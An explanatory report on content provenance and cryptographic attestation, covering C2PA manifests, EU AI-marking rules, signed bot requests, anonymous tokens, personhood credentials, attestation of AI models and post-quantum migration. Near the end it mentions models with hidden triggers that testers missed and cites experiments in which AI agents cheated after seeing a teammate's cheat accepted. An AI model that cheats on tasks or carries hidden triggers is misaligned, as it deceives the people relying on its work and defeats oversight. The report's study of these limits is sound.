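4. It signs the claim with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate shows whose key it is.
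5. It bundles the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and embeds this in the image file.

If an editor crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program creates a new manifest with a new hash and signature. This manifest records the crop and refers to the original photograph as an "ingredient", so a reader can trace the picture back to the camera.

Under the C2PA specification, software that reads the file checks the signature, the time stamp, whether the issuer has revoked the certificate, the assertions, the earlier versions and finally the image itself. If someone alters the picture without adding a new manifest, its hash will no longer match. An assertion changed from "AI-generated" to "photograph" will also fail to match its hash in the signed claim.

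This process doesn't use a sample of normal images, so it has no baseline to contaminate. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that the signature comes from the maker of the software or hardware that created the claim. A valid signature therefore shows that the claim came from that maker's product and hasn't been altered since, but it doesn't show that the claim is true. If someone points a signing camera at a screen that displays an AI-generated picture, the camera will correctly record that it took a photograph, and a viewer may wrongly conclude that the scene was real.

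The signature is also only as trustworthy as the private key is secure. If someone steals a key or tricks a device into signing a false record, the file will pass the check until the issuer revokes the certificate. Revocation could then cast doubt on honest files signed with the same key. The working group's specification lets a named person add a signed statement about their role in making a file, but proving who that person is remains a separate problem.

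Honest users can lose the record by accident. Anthropic lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots as ways a file can lose its metadata. Anyone can also delete the manifest on purpose, which leaves an ordinary file with no sign of tampering. An image without a record might therefore be an AI image that someone re-saved, or a photograph from a camera that doesn't support the standard.

A more basic limitation of signed records for detecting AI text is that plain text has nowhere to store metadata. A record attached to a PDF or Word document doesn't follow a paragraph that someone copies into an email. A word processor could sign an essay, but the signature, like a keystroke record, would not show who composed the words. Nemecek and colleagues note that when a file carries both a watermark and a signed record, editing can make the two inconsistent.

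### Duties to mark AI output

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, so that others can detect AI's involvement. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, though the European Commission's timeline gave certain providers with systems already on the market until 2 December. The Act limits the requirement to what is technically feasible, taking into account cost and the state of the art.

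The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, and the Commission's list includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The code generally requires both signed metadata and a watermark for images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs. For plain text it requires only a watermark, with an exception for very short passages. Anything longer than 200 tokens should carry one. At 200 tokens, Nemecek and colleagues' detector caught 39% of marked prose.

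Signatories must provide a way to detect their marks, normally free of charge. They may restrict detectors of text watermarks to verified experts, because the results can mislead. They have until 2 February 2027 to make their detection systems work together. One option is to put a public signpost in the content showing which company's detector to use, which would reduce the need to test every text against every key. The code makes detectors that work without a mark, such as those based on style, optional because its drafters did not consider them mature enough to meet the law's requirements.

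The code is less strict about what happens to metadata after publication. Signatories must try to preserve existing metadata when their AI systems transform a file, but the code only encourages signatories that run online platforms or search engines to keep it.

Article 50 separately requires organisations that use AI to put visible labels on deepfakes, meaning realistic AI content that could pass for genuine, and on AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission notes that such text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, so a newspaper that meets both conditions can lawfully publish an AI-drafted article without a visible label. Barnes & Thornburg, a US law firm, reports that AI transparency rules also took effect in California in August 2026, and that laws generally don't require people to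 disclose every use of AI.

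## Cryptographic attestation of people, devices and AI agents

Websites can also ask visitors for an attestation, a statement about a person, device or program that is signed so others can check it. An agent can sign its requests, a phone can report that its software is unmodified, and a person can hold a credential that its issuer gives each person only once. Checking these statements doesn't require a sample of normal activity, so contamination and drift in such samples don't affect the result. But each statement proves only one narrow fact, and none proves that a person composed a message or is still at the keyboard.

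Like C2PA's signed records, these attestations rely on digital signatures, which anyone with the public key can check. If the algorithm is sound, nobody without the private key can sign a new message. A copied signature still passes the check, though, so the checker often sends a random number, called a challenge, for the signer to include in the signed message.

A signature alone proves control of a key. Anything more depends on what an issuer checked before vouching for that key.

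| Evidence | What a successful check proves | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Signed web request | Someone with a key published at a certain web address signed it | Whether the operator is honest, and who sent the agent |
| Anonymous token | An issuer approved whoever obtained the token | Who is using it now |
| Device attestation | A certified chip reported approved software | Who or what is operating the device |
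| Personhood credential | The issuer gave this credential to one person, who can't get a second | Whether that person is the one using it |

### Signed requests from declared agents

Web Bot Auth is a protocol for crawlers and agents that are willing to identify themselves. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

1. The operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key in a directory on its own website.
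2. For each request, the agent signs at least the name of the site it is visiting, the address of the directory, and the times when the signature was made and will expire.
3. The site fetches the directory, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature.
4. The site applies its own policy to that address, such as a limit on requests per minute.

Until now, sites have mostly relied on the name an agent gives itself, which any program can copy, or on lists of internet addresses. A signature is much harder to fake. But according to Meunier and Major, a valid signature doesn't show who runs the agent, whether it is harmless or whether it has permission to do what it is doing. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and start again under a new one.

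The minimum signature covers the name of the site but not the page or the action. Anyone who obtains a copy can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires, which should take no more than 24 hours under the draft's recommendation. Agents can prevent most of this by signing more of the request. Stolen keys are harder to deal with because the protocol has no way to revoke them. The operator can delete a key from its directory, but sites will accept it until their saved copies expire, which would take up to a day with the settings in the draft's example.

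The protocol is not yet a standard, but the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, has set up a working group for it. The charter on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page gives April 2026 as the target for submitting the main specification for approval, but the 1 September version was still a working draft.

Companies have adopted the protocol anyway. CHEQ, which sells bot protection, reports that Google began signing its crawlers' requests in June 2026 and that Shopify and OpenAI also use the protocol. Amazon has adopted it for a service that runs browsing agents, according to PPC Land. Akamai, which handles traffic for many websites, checks the signatures and lets customers decide whether to admit, delay or block each verified bot. These reports don't include the share of agent traffic that is signed.

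Signed requests could help a site remove bot traffic from its reference data. Suppose bots make 57.5% of page requests, as on Cloudflare's chart, and 40% of those bot requests are signed. Removing the signed requests lowers the bot share of the remaining requests to 45%. The site can also use signed visits as labelled examples of agent behaviour, although agents that identify themselves may behave differently from those that hide.

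The remaining unsigned traffic is no more certain to be human than before. Meunier and Major write that a site that sees no signature has "learned nothing about the sender". The IETF group's charter also excludes techniques for distinguishing undeclared bots from people.

### Anonymous tokens and blind signing

Signing every request with the same identity suits a search engine, but it would let websites track a private person. Privacy Pass lets visitors prove that they have passed a check without revealing which visitor they are. The IETF published the main Privacy Pass specifications in June 2024. Apple had introduced a version called Private Access Tokens for iPhones and Macs in 2022, with Cloudflare and Fastly among the first issuers.

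When a site asks for a token, the visitor's browser generates a random one and disguises it. An attester then checks the visitor. In Apple's system, Apple confirms that the request comes from a genuine device and an account in good standing. The issuer signs the disguised token, the browser removes the disguise, and the site checks the signature with the issuer's public key.

One version uses RSA, a signature algorithm from the 1970s. The public key consists of a large number N and an exponent e, and the private key is another exponent, d. They are chosen so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d, and keeping only the remainder after division by N, gives back the original number. The signature on a token's hash m is mᵈ. To get it without revealing m, the browser picks a random number r and sends

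m′ = m × rᵉ mod N.

The issuer raises this to the power d and returns mᵈ × r. The browser divides by r and is left with mᵈ, a normal signature on m.

An example with unrealistically small numbers uses N = 33, e = 3, d = 7, m = 5 and r = 2. The browser computes 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the remainder after division by 33, which is 7. The issuer computes 7⁷, which leaves a remainder of 28, and the browser divides this by 2 to get 14. The site checks that 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5, which confirms that 14 is the issuer's signature on 5, even though the issuer saw only 7.

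This prevents tracking because any token the issuer sees later could have come from any of the disguised values it signed. For every pairing of a token with a disguised value, some r would connect the two. More computing power wouldn't help the issuer, because the data it holds doesn't contain the information needed to pick the right pairing.

The site may still recognise a visitor by internet address or cookies. A dishonest issuer could also use different keys for different people. If it split a million people evenly among 1,000 keys, each token would identify its holder as one of about 1,000. Browsers therefore need a way to confirm that everyone is given the same key.

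Blind signing protects privacy but also makes tokens easy to pass on, because nothing in a token identifies the person who obtained it. A site can prevent stockpiling by requiring a token made for its own fresh challenge, and an issuer can limit how many tokens each device gets. Neither measure stops someone from getting a token on a genuine phone and immediately passing it to a bot.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a related system that would let a site admit wanted bots and limit their request rates without linking a request to a particular sender. The draft is an individual proposal, not a document of the Web Bot Auth group.

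### Device attestation

Apple's tokens rely on the device to prove that it is genuine. In a typical design, the manufacturer puts a private key into a protected chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. As the device starts, the chip records hashes of the software that loads. When a service sends a challenge, the chip signs it together with those hashes. The service checks the signature and certificate, then compares the hashes with those of approved software.

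Apple and Google offer app developers two services, App Attest and Play Integrity, built on similar hardware. The IETF published a general architecture for remote attestation in 2023, but the manufacturers decide which devices and software qualify.

Device attestation can keep out bots that pretend to be phones, but many browsing agents run in an ordinary, unmodified browser on the user's own computer, so they would pass a check for unmodified software. A rack of genuine phones controlled by a program would pass too. Device attestation is therefore weakest against the agents that are hardest to recognise from their network connection or browser.

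Passkeys come closer to proving that a person is present. A passkey is a private key that the user's device will use only after a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. If a shop asks for one at the checkout, a valid response shows that somebody able to unlock the device approved the payment at that moment, provided that the device enforces the check. An agent may still have chosen the goods, and it can take over again right after the approval.

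### One credential per person

In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues describe a way for people to prove that they are real without giving their names. They require that an issuer give each person at most one credential and that nobody be able to link a person's activity across websites, even if the websites and the issuer share their records.

A credential of this kind could work as follows:

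1. The issuer checks that the applicant is a person it hasn't enrolled before, for instance with an identity document, a meeting or a biometric scan.
2. The applicant's phone generates a secret number, s, and the issuer adds a value derived from s to a public list.
3. When the person joins a website, the phone combines s with the site's name to compute a pseudonym.
4. The phone also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the site that the pseudonym comes from a secret on the list without revealing which one.

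A second attempt to join the same site produces the same pseudonym, so the site can refuse it. A different site gets a different pseudonym, and nobody without s can link the two.

World ID, from a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, is the best-known deployed example. A device called the Orb photographs a person's eyes, converts the iris patterns into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled. By 2025, the company reported that it had verified more than ten million people.

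Checking that someone is new gets harder as the list grows. If each comparison has a probability p of wrongly matching two different people, and N people have enrolled, a newcomer is wrongly rejected with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each comparison has a one-in-a-billion error rate, the chance of wrongly rejecting a new person is 1% when the list holds ten million people and 63% when it holds a billion. A worldwide system would therefore need far lower error rates, or another way for wrongly rejected people to enrol.

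### Lent credentials and delegated tasks

A credential also can't show that the person using it is the person who enrolled. In 2023, TechCrunch reported a black market in which people in China bought World IDs verified elsewhere. Issuers can make this harder by requiring regular renewal or by comparing the user's face with the photo taken at enrolment. But a willing seller can still renew the credential and look into a camera whenever the buyer asks.

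The credentials still make large-scale abuse more expensive. If people rent theirs out for $20, a spammer who wants 10,000 accounts has to pay $200,000. That would deter someone who expects to earn $5 per account, but probably not a government running an influence campaign.

People may also have good reasons to give their credentials to an agent. Adler and colleagues see this as a use for the credentials, since an agent could show that it acts for a real person without naming that person. A concert site could allow two tickets per pseudonym and would not need to distinguish fans from their agents. The same credential is much less useful to a researcher collecting human writing, because its holder can submit a chatbot's essay.

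Web Bot Auth does not yet offer this kind of delegation. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines "signed agents" as ones that mainly follow end users' instructions, but the platform that runs the agent signs the requests. The signature identifies the platform, so a site relying on it alone can't block one abusive customer without blocking the platform's other customers. A request can carry a second signature from another party, but Meunier and Major specify that the second signature does not express authorisation or consent.

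### Exclusion, surveillance and control by issuers

Any required credential shuts out people who can't get it. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official identification. Others have an older phone, or an eye condition that interferes with a scan. Device attestation can also shut out people who install their own operating system or use an uncommon browser.

In 2023, Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have brought device attestation to ordinary websites. Critics feared that sites would turn away all unapproved browsers. The designers considered withholding attestation from a small share of requests, even on approved devices, so that any site requiring it would lose some genuine customers. Google abandoned the proposal that November.

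Adler and colleagues favour several issuers with different kinds of checks. This helps people whom one issuer rejects, but it weakens the limit of one credential per person. With five independent issuers, someone could hold five credentials. They accept a small, bounded number of credentials per person, which seems reasonable, since a limit of five accounts would still severely restrict anyone who wants thousands.

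The designers respond to concerns about surveillance mainly with cryptography. Blind signatures and separate pseudonyms stop issuers from using the credential to track people across the web. They don't stop a website from also asking for a name, or a government from requiring the credential for ordinary browsing. A permanent pseudonym also means that someone banned from a site by mistake can't return by opening a new account.

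Enrolling people by iris scan, as World does, creates biometric records. In 2024, data protection authorities in Spain and Hong Kong ordered World's operators to stop scanning. The company says it deletes the images from its scanner, the Orb, by default and splits the iris codes into encrypted parts held by separate organisations. That lowers the risk from a single breach, but users still have to trust the scanner.

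Control by a few companies is a more immediate concern with signed agents. *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, an Agent Community post with no named author, supports signing requests but objects that Cloudflare both controls access to sites and judges which agents get it. The protocol itself lets any operator publish a key and any site check it without Cloudflare. PPC Land reports that Cloudflare has also proposed a format for lists of agents' keys that anyone can host. Neither point fully answers the objection, because the many sites that follow Cloudflare's classification may still block agents it doesn't recognise.

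### Attesting AI systems

The same methods can help establish which AI model is running. This matters for detectors that compare a model with its own past behaviour, because an unannounced update can make their reference data obsolete.

A developer can hash every file in a tested model and sign the list of hashes. Anyone who downloads the model can then check that the files match. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released a specification for signing models this way. It works well for downloaded models, but customers who use a model over the internet can't do this check because they don't have the files.

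For remote models, the operator can use servers with attestation chips. The chip keeps a running value and updates it each time a component loads:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the component).

Changing any component, or the order in which components load, changes the final value. The chip signs that value together with the customer's challenge, and the customer compares it with the value for the system that testers examined. If the measured software also checks the hashes of the model files before loading them, the result covers the model too. Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses a related design, in which a user's device sends data only to servers whose software appears in a public log.

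Someone with physical access to a server may be able to defeat attestation. In the TEE.fail attack (2025), researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read memory traffic and extract attestation keys from servers with Intel and AMD protections. An operator with such a key could report that a server is running approved software while it runs something else. Attestation therefore guards better against remote tampering than against tampering by the company that owns the machines.

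A tamper-evident log can record what the system did afterwards. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, represents the whole log. Changing an old entry changes the root. With about a million entries, 20 hashes are enough to prove that a particular entry is included. Outsiders have to keep copies of the root, or the operator could rewrite the log and publish a new root undetected. The log also can't reveal an action that nobody recorded.

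Attestation doesn't show that a model behaves well. If testers missed a hidden trigger, the attested model still contains it. Even a well-tested model can act differently when given new instructions or tools, or when working alongside other agents. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, though their model files could have been identical. An operator would also have to attest the instructions and tools, and no one can know in advance what messages an agent will read.

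Exact matching is also inconvenient because compressing a model to cut its running costs changes its hash, even if its behaviour hardly changes. The operator must then either test the new version or ask customers to accept an untested one.

### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

All these systems assume that nobody can work out a private key from a public one. In December 2026 it emerged that AI had weakened this assumption for some algorithms. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December three US government bodies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.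 Eight technology companies backed the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't remove them. The companies say the US post-quantum standards are unaffected and the public faces no immediate threat. They plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended. They did not name the algorithms, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

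In a statement of 3 December, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) said it had assessed results reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also urged organisations to speed up their transition to them, starting with critical systems. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that NIST's expression of confidence seems to refer to Anthropic's published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards, not the secret findings. The joint statement covers the secret findings, but it relies on the word of the companies that made them.

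Specialists have tried to infer which algorithms are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that the NSA told operators to look for several algorithms, including Ed25519 and the elliptic curve P-256, but did not list RSA. Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced, because earlier NSA guidance already preferred the larger curve P-384 and RSA with long keys, so the advisory might have looked the same without a new attack. Soghoian adds that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, though cryptographers can use "broken" for attacks that are still impractical.

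If Valsorda is right, several of the systems described here are vulnerable. Meunier and Major use Ed25519 and RSA in their examples, and Apple's App Attest uses P-256. An attacker with a practical method for deriving private keys from public ones could impersonate a signed agent without stealing anything, because the agent's public key is already in the directory.

### Post-quantum signatures and old records

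Short-lived signatures are the easiest to replace. A Web Bot Auth signature normally expires within a day, so the operator can publish a new kind of key and sites can stop accepting the old kind. The main drawback is size. An Ed25519 signature is 64 bytes, while one from the smallest version of ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, is 2,420 bytes. Sending that much with every request is a noticeable burden for a busy crawler.

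Anonymous tokens are harder to move to post-quantum signatures, because ML-DSA doesn't provide blind signing. The standard Privacy Pass tokens use RSA or P-384. If someone broke RSA, they could forge new tokens but couldn't link old tokens to the people who obtained them, because that protection doesn't depend on RSA being hard to break. However, an eavesdropper who recorded the encrypted connection during enrolment could later read the identity documents sent over it if the key exchange used an algorithm that has since been weakened.

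Devices may stay in use for a decade or more with attestation keys that nobody can replace. Hurst explains that issuing a new certificate doesn't prevent forgeries made under the old root certificate, because any program that still trusts the old root will accept them, even if it also trusts the new one. Everyone has to remove the old root, which cuts off devices that can't be updated.

A signature can't authenticate a record on its own once the algorithm behind it is broken. If a camera signed a photograph in 2024 with such an algorithm, the signature would still match, but a forger could make an equally good one and date it 2024. Before forgery becomes possible, an archivist can protect the record by having a timestamping service use a post-quantum algorithm to sign a hash of the photograph and its signature. The timestamp shows that both existed before anyone could have forged them.

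The secrecy around the discoveries makes it hard to know how much time there is, or whether some old signatures are already doubtful. The companies say the weaknesses "have always existed", and Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about them. Until someone publishes the details, outsiders can't name a date before which signatures made with the affected algorithms are safe. A hash printed in a newspaper in 2021 avoids this uncertainty, because its date doesn't depend on a signature.

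US agencies were already due to retire RSA and other older algorithms by 2030, according to CyberScoop, and Soghoian reports that NIST will soon publish a faster timetable. Replacing these algorithms once may not be enough. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that an AI model had helped to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected.

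NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) recommends building systems that keep running while their algorithms are replaced. Hurst suggests that buyers ask a hardware vendor, before signing a contract, how to change the algorithm that a device uses to check its own software, because the change may require replacing the circuit board.
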